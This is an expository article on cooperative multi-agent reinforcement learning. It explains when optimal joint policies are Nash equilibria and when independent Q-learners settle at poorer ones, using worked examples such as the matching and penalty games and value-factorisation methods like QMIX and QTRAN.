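# Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes, and When Independent Greedy Learners Reach Them

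## Joint decisions, best responses and independent learners

In a cooperative multi-agent decision problem, several decision makers, or agents, act in the same environment at the same time and receive one shared reward. For example, a group of warehouse robots might earn credit only for orders the whole group has cleared. No agent has a reason to work against another, but coordination is difficult because each agent controls only its own action. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is an arrangement in which no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. With reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour from the rewards it receives. Combining these ideas raises the question of whether a team whose agents each learn on their own will end up behaving as well as it could.

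### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of one agent acting over time. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward seven steps away counts for a little under half as much as an immediate one. "Markov" here means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

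A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Among all policies at least one deterministic policy is best from every state at once, and its Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

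Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over next actions a′. An agent needs only these Q-values to act optimally. In every state, it takes the greedy action, which is the one with the highest Q-value.

The equation has exactly one solution, even though the unknown Q-values appear on both sides. Applying the right-hand side to any two tables of Q-values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeating the calculation from any starting table converges to the same solution.

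Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a small case. An agent stands in a corridor with a left cell, a middle cell and an exit on the right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the exit pays 1, after which nothing more happens, and γ = 0.9. That leaves two states in which there is anything to decide. In the middle cell, moving right gives

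V(middle) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(middle) = 0.8 + 0.18 V(middle)

so V(middle) = 0.8 / 0.82 = 0.976. The same reasoning one cell back gives V(left) = 0.72 × 0.976 + 0.18 V(left), or 0.857. Moving left from the middle cell would be worth 0.792, so the greedy choice there is to go right. Anyone who starts from zeros and repeats the Bellman calculation gets 0.8, then 0.944, then 0.970 for the middle cell, and 0, 0.576 and 0.783 for the left one. The left cell lags because the value of the exit has to travel back through the middle.

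### Several agents, one reward

Craig Boutilier's multi-agent MDP, from 1996, keeps the structure of an MDP but splits the action among n agents. Each agent i picks an action aᵢ from its own set, and the transition and reward both depend on the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Every agent sees the full state and receives the same reward. A joint policy is the combination of all the agents' policies.

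If a single controller picks every component of the joint action, this is an ordinary MDP with a large action set. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions, but the theory is unchanged. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a best joint policy, once computed, is trivial to distribute, because each agent can look at the state and carry out its own component.

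Now suppose two agents stand in the corridor behind a cart. Each can push or wait. If both push, the cart moves one cell to the right with probability 0.8; if either waits, it stays put. When both always push, the values are the same as for the lone agent, 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left.

Agents that randomise separately cannot produce every distribution over joint actions, because the probability of each joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Suppose the team wants both agents to push half the time, both to wait half the time, and never one to push alone. If the agents push with probabilities p and q, then pq = ½ and (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½. The first condition requires p > 0 and the second requires q < 1, so the probability that the first agent pushes alone, p(1 − q), is above zero. No pair of separate policies can therefore produce this distribution,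 but a coin toss that both agents can see does. Garrido-Merchán describes the difference as one call to a random number generator versus a separate call for each agent.

This does not lower the value a fully informed team can achieve, because some best joint policy is deterministic. It matters when several joint actions are equally good and the agents have not agreed which to use. In a game with a reward of 10 when two agents choose the same action and 0 otherwise, agents that each toss their own coin earn 5 on average.

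### Best responses and equilibria

π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of every agent except i. A policy of agent i is a best response to π₋ᵢ if no other policy gives agent i a higher return with π₋ᵢ fixed. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy is a best response to the others. The Nash gap of a joint policy is the most that any single agent could gain by changing only its own policy. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive otherwise.

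Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, call an equilibrium optimal if no other equilibrium has greater value. When the agents share a reward, an equilibrium is optimal if and only if it attains the highest value of any joint policy, because the best joint policy is itself an equilibrium, as the first case below proves.

The reverse does not hold, as the cart example shows. If both agents always wait, the cart never moves and the team earns nothing. An agent that starts pushing alone still earns nothing, so neither agent can improve the outcome by itself. The Nash gap is therefore zero and the joint policy is an equilibrium, but its value is 0 when 0.857 is achievable.

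Garrido-Merchán connects the definition to learning by considering agents that each repeatedly replace their policy with the greedy choice given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, a joint policy that no agent's greedy step changes. A single agent improving its policy this way can stop only at the best value, but several agents doing it together may have many stopping points with different values. A team of learners that has "converged to a Nash equilibrium" therefore does not necessarily perform well.

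What makes best responses computable is that an agent whose partners do not change faces an ordinary MDP. The partners' choices become part of the environment's randomness:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ, and the same averaging gives agent i's reward. The optimal policies of this smaller MDP are exactly agent i's best responses. If the partner behind the cart pushes half the time, pushing moves the cart with probability 0.4, and the middle cell is worth 0.4 / 0.46 = 0.870. Waiting there for one step is worth 0.783, so pushing is the best response even to a partner this unreliable.

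The reduction fails while the partners are learning. If the partner starts by pushing half the time and gradually comes to push always, the correct Q-value of pushing in the middle cell rises from 0.870 to 0.976, although the cart, the corridor and the reward stay the same. If the partner shifts towards waiting instead, the correct value falls towards zero. Garrido-Merchán states that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact when their policies are frozen, and that every run in which all the agents learn at once violates this condition. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

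### Learning Q-values from experience

So far the agent has known the transition rule and the reward. Q-learning does without them. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in s′, and adjusts one number in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The bracket is the gap between a new sample of the action's value and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes. If the lone agent in the corridor starts with all estimates at zero and α = 0.1, its first successful step from the middle cell to the exit raises the estimate for that move to 0.1. The next time it steps from the left cell to the middle, the sample is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the estimate for that move rises to 0.009. The reward's effect on the estimates spreads backwards one cell at a time. A game with one state and one step has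 no next state, so the update moves Q(a) towards r.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. The proof assumes that the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, that rewards are bounded, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the learning rates for each entry add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on do.

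An agent that always makes the greedy choice will generally break the third condition, since it may never return to an action that looked bad once. It needs exploration, meaning that it sometimes chooses actions that do not look best in order to learn their value. Two rules are common:

- Under epsilon-greedy exploration the agent makes the greedy choice with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random otherwise.
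- Under Boltzmann exploration it picks action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where T is a "temperature". With two actions valued at 10 and 5, a temperature of 50 gives the better one a probability of 0.525, barely more than a coin toss, and a temperature of 1 gives it 0.993.

Agents usually lower ε or T over time, so that they explore early and exploit late.

For a single agent, the choice between these rules affects how fast it learns and how much reward it earns along the way, but not the values its estimates converge to. With several agents, the choice can affect those values too, because one agent's exploration changes the rewards another observes. In the matching game, which gives a reward of 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, an agent whose partner picks uniformly at random learns that each of its two actions is worth 5. These estimates are correct for the partner's behavior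 so far, but they give the agent no reason to prefer either action.

### Independent learners and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier distinguish two ways for a team to use Q-learning. An independent learner keeps Q-values only for its own actions and updates them from the shared reward, ignoring the other agents' actions. A joint-action learner observes the other agents' actions and keeps a Q-value for each joint action. For the two agents behind the cart, an independent learner stores two Q-values per state and a joint-action learner stores four. With five agents and four actions each, those numbers become four and 1,024. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), Tan used independent learners in 1993, and Claus and Boutilier later gave them that name.

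A joint-action learner still has to choose its own component, and the value of that component depends on what the partners are about to do. Claus and Boutilier have each agent count the others' past actions and treat the relative frequencies as predictions. The expected value of an own action is then

EV(aᵢ) = Σ Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Pr(a₋ᵢ)

where Pr(a₋ᵢ) is the predicted probability of the others' actions, and the agent uses these expected values in place of Q-values when it explores or acts greedily.

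In the matching game, the extra information helped much less than one would expect. Claus and Boutilier ran both kinds of learner with Boltzmann exploration and a falling temperature, and averaged the results over 100 trials. The independent learners coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two matches in about half the trials. The joint-action learners did only somewhat better after the same number of interactions. As the formula above shows, a joint-action learner averages its detailed table over its predictions before it picks an action, and the result is roughly the number that an independent learner estimates directly.

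It is less clear how far to trust independent learning in general. Each learner's Q-values average over whatever its partners did during training, and Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem does not cover partners that change. Amato regards it as an open question which assumptions make independent Q-learning converge, and to what. Still, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* reports good performance from independent learners on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of cooperative combat tasks in a video game and a far larger problem than any matching game. Independent learners can therefore do well without a guarantee, but one has to examine the particular game to know whether they will. In a small game, one can check every number by hand.

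### What the agents can see

Under full observation, every agent sees the whole state at every step, as in the multi-agent MDP. Under partial observation, each agent receives only its own signal about the state, which may omit or blur what another agent sees. The shared-reward problem then becomes a decentralised partially observable MDP (decentralised POMDP), introduced later with the two-agent tiger problem.

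In the cases that follow, we ask whether the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium and, if it is, whether agents that learn and choose separately reach it or stop at a worse equilibrium. We also ask how far the answers still hold when each agent sees only part of the state.

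## Two agents choosing left or right: an optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium

In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), the paper behind the multi-agent MDP, Craig Boutilier uses an example with two agents at a single state. Each agent goes left or right. They do well if they go the same way and badly if they do not:

| | Agent 2 left | Agent 2 right |
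|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 right** | 0 | 1 |

The entries are the optimal Q-values Q*(s, a) of the joint actions. Both agents know the whole table, so they have nothing left to learn. Any remaining difficulty comes from the agents choosing their parts of the joint action separately.

### Why an optimal joint policy is an equilibrium

The value is 1 if both agents go left or both go right. If one agent alone switches direction, the value drops to 0, so both joint policies are Nash equilibria. Likewise, in every multi-agent MDP, an optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. To prove this, let V*(s) be the highest value that any joint policy reaches from state s, and let π* be an optimal joint policy, so its value is V*(s) in every state s.

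1. Choose any agent i and let it switch to any other policy π′ᵢ, while the others keep theirs.
2. The combination (π′ᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) is itself a joint policy.
3. No joint policy is worth more than V*(s) in any state, so this one is not either.
4. V*(s) is what the team had before the switch. Agent i has therefore gained nothing in any state, and π*ᵢ was a best response.
5. The choice of agent was arbitrary, so every agent's policy is a best response and the Nash gap is zero.

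The third step depends on the shared reward, because the deviating agent's reward is the same quantity that π* maximises. Suppose instead that each agent had its own reward. Both get 1 when they match, but if agent 1 goes right while agent 2 goes left, agent 1 gets 1.5 and agent 2 gets nothing. Going left together still has the highest total, 2 against 1.5, but agent 1 would gain by switching to right.

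The same argument applies when several or all agents change policy together, because the result is still a joint policy and its value cannot exceed V*. So no group of agents can gain by deviating from an optimal joint policy. This is a stronger property than Nash equilibrium, which only requires that no single agent can gain by deviating.

### Checking an equilibrium one state at a time

The definition of an equilibrium compares whole policies, and an agent has infinitely many of those if it can randomise. A much smaller check is enough. Given a joint policy π, average its Q-values over what the other agents do:

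Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Q^π(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the value of joint action a in state s when the team follows π afterwards. The joint policy is an equilibrium exactly when every agent, in every state, uses only actions with the highest Q̄ᵢ. Equivalently, it is a fixed point of the agents' greedy steps, except that an agent may switch between equally good actions.

Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, prove the equivalence as Proposition E.1. For agents with separate policies, they show that three claims amount to the same thing:

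- **On average:** no agent can raise the team's expected value by switching alone, where the start state is random and every state has a positive chance of being drawn.
- **In every state:** no agent can raise the value of any state by switching alone.
- **One step:** no agent can gain in any state by changing its action once, with the team following π from the next step on.

The one-step claim implies the every-state claim by induction. If an agent gains nothing by using a deviation for one step and then returning to πᵢ, it also gains nothing by using it for two steps, because neither step adds anything. The same holds for any finite number of steps. As that number grows, discounting shrinks the value of all later rewards towards zero, so using the deviation forever also gains nothing.

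The other direction also holds, but the published argument for it has a gap. It concludes that a deviation that gains nothing in the long run also gains nothing over one step, but a policy can do well on its first move and badly later. To prove the result, suppose agent i could gain in state s by taking some action b once and then following πᵢ. A policy that takes b whenever the agent is in s and follows πᵢ everywhere else gains on every visit to s and loses nowhere. It is therefore worth more than πᵢ from s, which contradicts the every-state claim.

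The average claim follows because each agent has one policy that is a best response from every state. If switching to that policy raises the value of one state, it lowers the value of none, so the average rises as long as the improved state has positive weight. If some states had zero weight, a joint policy could satisfy the average condition while acting badly in a state that the team never starts from and never reaches.

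### Equilibria below the optimum

The converse fails, and the left-or-right table is enough to show it. Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 go right. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, use the same game and write the team's expected value as

(1 − p)(1 − q) + pq = 1 − p − q + 2pq

Agent 1 controls only p, and the terms containing p sum to p(2q − 1). Its best choice is therefore p = 1 if q > ½ and p = 0 if q < ½, and every p is equally good if q = ½. The same holds for agent 2 with p and q swapped, so the game has exactly three equilibria: both left, both right, and both tossing a fair coin. The coin-tossing equilibrium has value 0.5, and its Nash gap is zero because an agent whose partner tosses a fair coin matches it half the time whatever it does.

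This equilibrium is fragile. If agent 2 goes right with probability 0.51, agent 1's best response becomes always going right. If both agents shift to 0.6 together, the value rises to 0.52, although neither could have raised it alone.

Suppose instead that agents who mismatch lose only time and try again one step later, with γ = 0.9. If both toss coins, the value solves V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.909. A mismatch is then worth 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818, so left and right both average 0.909 and the one-step check confirms that coin-tossing is an equilibrium, although the optimum is still 1. The check has to use Q^π. Under the optimal Q-values, which are calculated as if the agents will match next time, a mismatch would be worth 0.9 and the average would be 0.95, more than coin-tossers earn.

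A suboptimal equilibrium can also be deterministic, as in the example of the two agents who both wait behind the cart. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the team still earns a reward at the suboptimal equilibrium. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the reward is the sum of one payoff for agents 1 and 2 and another for agents 2 and 3. The team earns 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1. Both are equilibria. When all choose 1, an agent that switches alone no longer matches a neighbour and gains nothing.

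### Choosing separately from the same table

Optimal joint policies are equilibria, but a team that knows the optimal Q-values may still fail to reach one. Suppose each agent finds the optimal joint actions in the left-or-right table and picks any action that occurs in at least one of them. We call these actions the agent's candidates. Left and right are both candidates for each agent, because left-left and right-right are both optimal. If agent 1 picks left and agent 2 picks right, the team earns 0.

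The agents can mismatch without either making a mistake. A mismatch is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could gain 1 by switching alone. If both switch at once, they mismatch again, which is one reason to let agents revise their policies in turn. Coordination also becomes less likely as the team grows. When n agents must all go the same way and each picks left or right at random, they succeed with probability 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is a half for two agents and about 6% for five.

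Garrido-Merchán traces the problem to the step that turns a shared-reward game into a single MDP over joint actions. That step keeps the optimal value but, when several joint actions are optimal, loses the information about which one each agent will try to play. A central planner doesn't need that information because it picks the whole joint action itself.

The exact condition for separate choice to succeed is easy to state. Let O(s) be the set of optimal joint actions in state s, and Cᵢ(s) the set of agent i's candidates. Every optimal joint action is a combination of candidates, by definition. Separate choice is certain to succeed if and only if the reverse also holds, so that every combination of candidates is optimal:

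C₁(s) × C₂(s) × … × Cₙ(s) = O(s)

Separate greedy choice always works if every combination of the agents' candidate actions is optimal, and can fail otherwise. We can check this by comparing the number of combinations with the number of optimal joint actions. In the left-or-right state there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations but only 2 optimal joint actions, so separate choice can fail. When the optimal joint action is unique, each agent has one candidate, so both counts are 1 and separate greedy choice always works.

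Ties are harmless in other cases too. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-step game in which agent 1's first action decides which of two payoff tables the agents face next, and agent 2's first action has no effect. One table pays 7 whatever they do. The other pays 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. At the first step, agent 1 has one optimal action, which leads to the second table, and agent 2 has two, so 1 × 2 = 2 joint actions are optimal. In the table that always pays 7, both actions are optimal for each agent, so all 2 × 2 = 4 joint actions are optimal. In the other table, the only optimal joint action is for both to choose B. The condition holds in all three states, so two agents who know Q* can choose separately throughout.

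In general, agents choosing among their candidates can fail to form an optimal joint action only if at least two of them have more than one candidate. If only one agent has a choice, any candidate it picks belongs to some optimal joint action. The other agents' actions in that joint action must be their only candidates, so the agents choose it.

### State games and an agreed order

Boutilier handles ties by treating each state as a separate small game. In the state game for s, the agents choose one joint action a and receive Q*(s, a). Since a joint policy that picks an optimal joint action in every state is optimal for the whole MDP, the agents can settle each state game on its own. Going left together in one state doesn't constrain what they do in the next, because the Q-values already include future rewards. Boutilier discusses coordinating in these games through conventions that a designer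 imposes, also called social laws, and through conventions that the agents learn.

An imposed convention needs only an order on the agents and an order on each agent's actions, both known to every agent. Agent 1 takes the first action in its order that belongs to some optimal joint action. Agent 2 takes the first action in its order that, together with agent 1's choice, belongs to some optimal joint action. The remaining agents continue in the same way. The choices made so far can always be completed to an optimal joint action, so the final joint action is optimal.

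The agents don't have to wait for one another or send messages, because each computes the whole procedure itself, including the steps of the agents before it, and then carries out its own part. With left ordered before right, both agents in the example go left and earn 1.

The order on the agents matters when the optimal joint action gives them different roles. Gupta and colleagues describe five drones of which exactly two must climb to relay communications. Ten of the 32 joint actions are optimal, and each drone climbs in some of these and stays in others. Suppose staying comes before climbing in the order on actions. Drones 1, 2 and 3 stay, since two others can still climb, and drones 4 and 5 then have to climb. Gupta and colleagues calculate that if every drone climbs independently with the same probability, the team succeeds with probability at most 0.3456, which it reaches when each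 drone climbs with probability 0.4. This limit applies only to identical independent policies, though they present it as a limit on independent policies in general. Drones that follow the ordering act independently of each other at the moment of choice and always succeed, but they need to know which drone they are.

A convention also requires the agents to agree on the Q-values, including which joint actions are tied. Suppose agent 1 estimates left-left at 1.00 and right-right at 0.99, while agent 2 estimates the reverse. Neither sees a tie, so neither uses the ordering, and agent 1 goes left while agent 2 goes right. Separately trained teams can have a related problem because each team's convention may work internally but conflict with the other's, as the Hanabi case will show.

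Solving the state games one by one is safe only if the agents coordinate in all of them, because Q* is calculated on the assumption that they will coordinate in every later state. Suppose we add a step before the left-or-right state, at which the agents can either stop and collect 0.7 or go on, with γ = 0.9. Going on has a Q* value of 0.9, so it is the optimal choice in the state game. But if the agents have no convention for the next state and toss coins there, going on is worth only 0.45, and they should have stopped.

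Agents can also escape a worse equilibrium if they see each other's actions before choosing their own. In Ding and colleagues' three-agent game, suppose agent 2 copies agent 1's action and agent 3 copies agent 2's. When all three are choosing 1, agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow, which raises the value from 1.2 to 2, so all three choosing 1 is no longer an equilibrium. This depends on who observes whom. If agent 2 instead observes both agents 1 and 3 and chooses 1 only when both do, neither of them gains by switching alone, and the value stays at 1.2.

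### Learning individual values that fit together

The ordering convention requires every agent to store a table of joint actions, which quickly becomes impractical. Value factorisation avoids this. During training, a central learner that sees everything fits a joint value, Q_tot, built from each agent's individual values, Qᵢ. After training, each agent keeps only its own Qᵢ and acts greedily on it. This works only if the agents' separate greedy choices together maximise Q_tot, a condition that Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) call individual-global-max in *QTRAN*. It resembles the counting condition above but is less restrictive. If left and right are equally good for the team, training can still break the tie by giving left a slightly higher individual value for both agents.

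The three best-known methods meet the condition in different ways. Value decomposition networks (VDN) make Q_tot the sum of the individual values, so each agent maximises the sum by maximising its own term. QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network whose weights cannot be negative. Q_tot then never falls when an individual value rises, so no joint action has a higher Q_tot than the one in which every agent takes its highest-valued action. Rashid and colleagues call such a mixture monotonic. QTRAN learns the joint value without restricting its form, and trains the individual values so that their sum equals the joint value at the agents' greedy joint action and is at least as large everywhere else. (Under partial observation there is also a correction term that does not depend on the actions.) The greedy joint action has the highest sum, and no other action's joint value exceeds its own sum,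 so the greedy joint action must be the best.

Ding and colleagues point out that when the joint value is a sum of per-agent values, every Nash equilibrium is optimal, because no agent's best action depends on what the others do.

#### What a monotone mixture cannot represent

Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent the left-or-right table. If agent 1's individual value for left is at least as high as for right, a monotone mixture must rank left-right at least as high as right-right, which would mean 0 ≥ 1. If its value for right is higher, the mixture must rank right-left at least as high as left-left, which gives the same contradiction. The original paper, *QMIX* (2018), states more generally that the method cannot represent a value function in which one agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

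A trained QMIX learner therefore only approximates the payoffs. If all four joint actions count equally and the learner minimises squared error, one best monotone fit gives 1 to left-left and ⅓ to each of the other three joint actions. Agents that act on it both go left and earn 1. Another fit has the same total error, ⅔, but gives ⅔ to left-left, right-right and left-right, and 0 to right-left. To produce it, agent 1 must prefer left and agent 2 must prefer right, so the agents choose left-right and earn 0. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives a non-monotonic payoff table with more than one best fit, and another in which the greedy joint action is wrong. More exploration or computing power does not help, because both cases already assume that the learner updates every joint action and minimises the error exactly.

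An imperfect fit can still lead to the right action, as *MAVEN* (2019) also notes. Rashid and colleagues give a table in which the reward is 8 if both agents choose B, 2 if both choose A and 1 if they differ. The best monotone fit keeps the 8 and sets the other three entries to 1.33, so QMIX agents still both choose B.

It can also cause a wrong choice at an earlier step. In the two-step game, VDN agents would choose the best joint action in the table that has a maximum reward of 8, but no sum of per-agent values fits that table, and VDN learned a value of only 6.51 for that action. The other table's value of 7 was higher, so the VDN agents went there and received 7. QMIX, which can represent both tables, learned the values correctly and received 8.

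Son and colleagues tested a harsher game with three actions each. The reward is 8 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. They trained all three methods for 20,000 steps with fully random exploration, so that the agents tried every joint action. VDN and QMIX agents both ended up with joint actions worth 0. With a random partner, the average reward is −5.33 for A and −4 for each of the other actions, so A looks worse unless each agent can count on the other to choose it. Independent learners have the same problem when they have to discover the rewards for themselves. QTRAN learned individual values of 3.84 and 4.16 for A, which add up to the correct 8, and its agents chose A together.

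QTRAN does not get rid of ties, however. If left-left is the greedy joint action in the left-or-right table, QTRAN's conditions require the individual values for right to add up to at least as much as those for left, since otherwise their sum would fall below the true value of right-right. But neither agent may value right above left, so each must value the two actions equally, and the team still needs a convention. Software that breaks exact ties by taking the first action on its list supplies one by accident, which is enough for the left-or-right game but would not be for the five drones.

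QTRAN's theoretical advantage has helped less in larger problems. Learners can only approximate its conditions, by adding penalties to the training loss, and Rashid and colleagues found that it barely beat independent learners on relatively easy StarCraft scenarios. QMIX had the highest win rate overall across the 14 scenarios they tested. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also reports that QTRAN beats VDN and QMIX in some domains but often loses to more recent methods. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) still use QMIX's condition in *Agent Q-Mix*, where it lets language-model agents decide separately which other agents to exchange messages with.

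#### An exact decomposition with the wrong choices

It is tempting to conclude that agents would choose well if only the decomposition were exact. Gupta and colleagues have a counterexample. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each has an individual value of 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1. A third term depends on both actions: 3 if both choose 0, −2 if they differ, and 0 if both choose 1. Adding the three terms gives

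| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 3 | −1 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | −1 | 2 |

The decomposition reproduces this table exactly, and the best joint action is for both agents to choose 0. But each agent acts only on its individual value and ignores the pairwise term, which contains the information that matters. Both therefore choose 1, and the team earns 2 instead of 3. The decomposition is not a VDN or QMIX mixture, since those have no pairwise term, and it does not satisfy individual-global-max.

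The separate greedy choices miss the optimum because of how the first decomposition divides the value between the individual and pairwise terms. Gupta and colleagues take the example as evidence that independent execution is itself the bottleneck, but the optimal joint action is unique, so two agents who knew the full table could each find their part of it. Separate greedy choices also reach the optimum under a different exact decomposition of the same table. If action 0 has an individual value of 1 and action 1 has 0, and the pairwise term is 1 when both choose 0, −2 for a mismatch and 2 when both choose 1, the sums are the same as before and the greedy choices earn 3. Once the agents have followed the first decomposition and both chosen 1, though, they are at a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone takes the team from 2 to −1.

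## The penalty and climbing games: independent Q-learners settle on an equilibrium, often a poor one

Two agents that know the optimal Q-values can fail only because they choose their actions separately. Learning the payoffs by playing is harder, because each agent's choices affect what the other learns. Claus and Boutilier studied this problem in games with one state and one step.

### How a falling temperature breaks a tie

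The first game is the matching game, which gives a reward of 10 for a match. If agent 2 picks action a with probability q, then a is worth 10q to agent 1 and b is worth 10(1 − q). If agent 2 always explores uniformly at random, q is 1/2 and the two values are equal. Sampling noise will leave each agent's estimate for one action slightly higher, but nothing makes the two agents prefer the same action.

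Boltzmann exploration links those preferences, because an agent that leans towards an action changes what its partner earns from it. Once agent 1's estimates have caught up with agent 2's behaviour, agent 1 picks a with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−10(2q − 1)/T))

If q exceeds ½ by a small amount x, this probability exceeds ½ by about 5x/T. At temperatures above 5, agent 1 therefore favors a less than agent 2 does, agent 2 responds by favoring it less still, and the bias dies out. Below 5 the bias grows. With T = 10, a partner that picks a 60% of the time leads agent 1 to pick it only 55% of the time. With T = 2, agent 1 picks it 73% of the time, which in turn leads agent 2 to pick it 91% of the time. So when the temperature falls below 5, whichever action the agents happen to favor becomes a convention.

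This fits the even split between the two matches in Claus and Boutilier's 100 trials. The estimates for the actions in the chosen match tended to 10, and those for the other actions tended to 0. Coordination averaged over the trials rose smoothly across 50 plays, but it did not rise smoothly within individual trials. The average mostly reflects how many pairs had settled by each play.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

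Claus and Boutilier argue that learners of this kind always settle. Their Theorem 1 covers independent and joint-action learners in repeated games with a shared reward, under four conditions:

1. Each agent's learning rates add up to infinity, and their squares add up to a finite number.
2. Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
3. At every step, each agent has a nonzero probability of choosing each of its actions.
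4. The probability that an agent takes an action that does not look best to it tends to zero.

The conclusion is that the agents eventually play a deterministic equilibrium. More exactly, for any small positive δ and η, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − δ, their chance of playing one is above 1 − η.

The first two conditions come from ordinary Q-learning. The third stops the agents from exploring on fixed schedules that happen to coincide. The fourth makes each agent act on what it has learned, so exploration has to die out, but the second requires it to die out slowly. An agent that explores with probability 1/t on play t will explore infinitely often, whereas one that explores with probability 0.9ᵗ will explore only about nine times. Cooling the temperature by a constant factor on every play cuts exploration off even faster, so many schedules used in practice do not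 strictly meet condition 2.

The argument for the theorem is informal. Suppose the agents mostly play a joint action that is not an equilibrium. Some agent then has a better reply, and as long as its partner mostly keeps playing the same action, it will sample that reply often enough for its estimated value to overtake that of its current action. The agent then switches. Because the reward is shared, each such switch raises it for both agents, so the switches cannot cycle and must end at an equilibrium. Leaving an equilibrium requires a dense burst of exploratory moves, which becomes less likely as exploration fades.

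Nothing in this argument favours the best equilibrium over any other. The theorem also gives no useful bound on the time to convergence. Every switch needs exploration, which fades over time, so agents that start several switches away from an equilibrium may take very long to reach it. The learning rate also falls, which makes early mistakes harder to correct.

### The penalty game

In the matching game both equilibria are optimal, so it cannot matter which one the agents reach. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game adds a worse one. Each agent has three actions, and k is zero or negative:

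| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | k | 0 | 10 |

There are three deterministic equilibria. Two of them, (a, a) and (c, c), are optimal, and (b, b) pays only 2.

Early in training, a partner's choices are close to uniformly random. Against such a partner, a averages (10 + 0 + k)/3 and b averages 2/3, so a looks better than b only if k > −8. The same holds for c. With k = −100, a and c both average −30, and both agents learn to prefer b. Once one agent plays b regularly, b is the other's best reply, so the other's estimates keep favoring it.

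A severe penalty also makes the optimum hard to hold while the agents explore. Suppose agent 2's greedy choice is a and it explores with epsilon-greedy. It then plays a with probability 1 − 2ε/3, and b and c with probability ε/3 each. With k = −100, the values for agent 1 are

- action a: 10(1 − 2ε/3) − 100ε/3 = 10 − 40ε
- action b: 2ε/3

so a stops being the best reply to a once ε passes 30/122, or about 0.25. For a general penalty the threshold is 30/(22 − k). At k = −8 it equals 1, which agrees with the calculation for a random partner, and at k = −1,000 it is below 0.03. The poor equilibrium has no such weakness. Against a partner whose greedy choice is b, action a is worth −30ε when k = −100, so b remains the best reply at every level of exploration.

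Exploration can help the team when the penalty is mild. With k = 0, the expected value of a against a partner that favours b is 10ε/3, which exceeds that of b when ε > 3/7. Claus and Boutilier varied k from 0 to −100 with joint-action learners, running 100 trials per setting, and found the same dependence on the penalty. They report that independent learners follow the same general pattern. They considered convergence to (b, b) virtually assured at k = −100, but the cooling experiments below show that this was too pessimistic.

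### Leaving a poor equilibrium on purpose

Joint-action learners stuck at (b, b) have both learned the whole payoff table, in which (a, a) gives five times the reward, but b is still the best reply to each one's prediction of the other's action.

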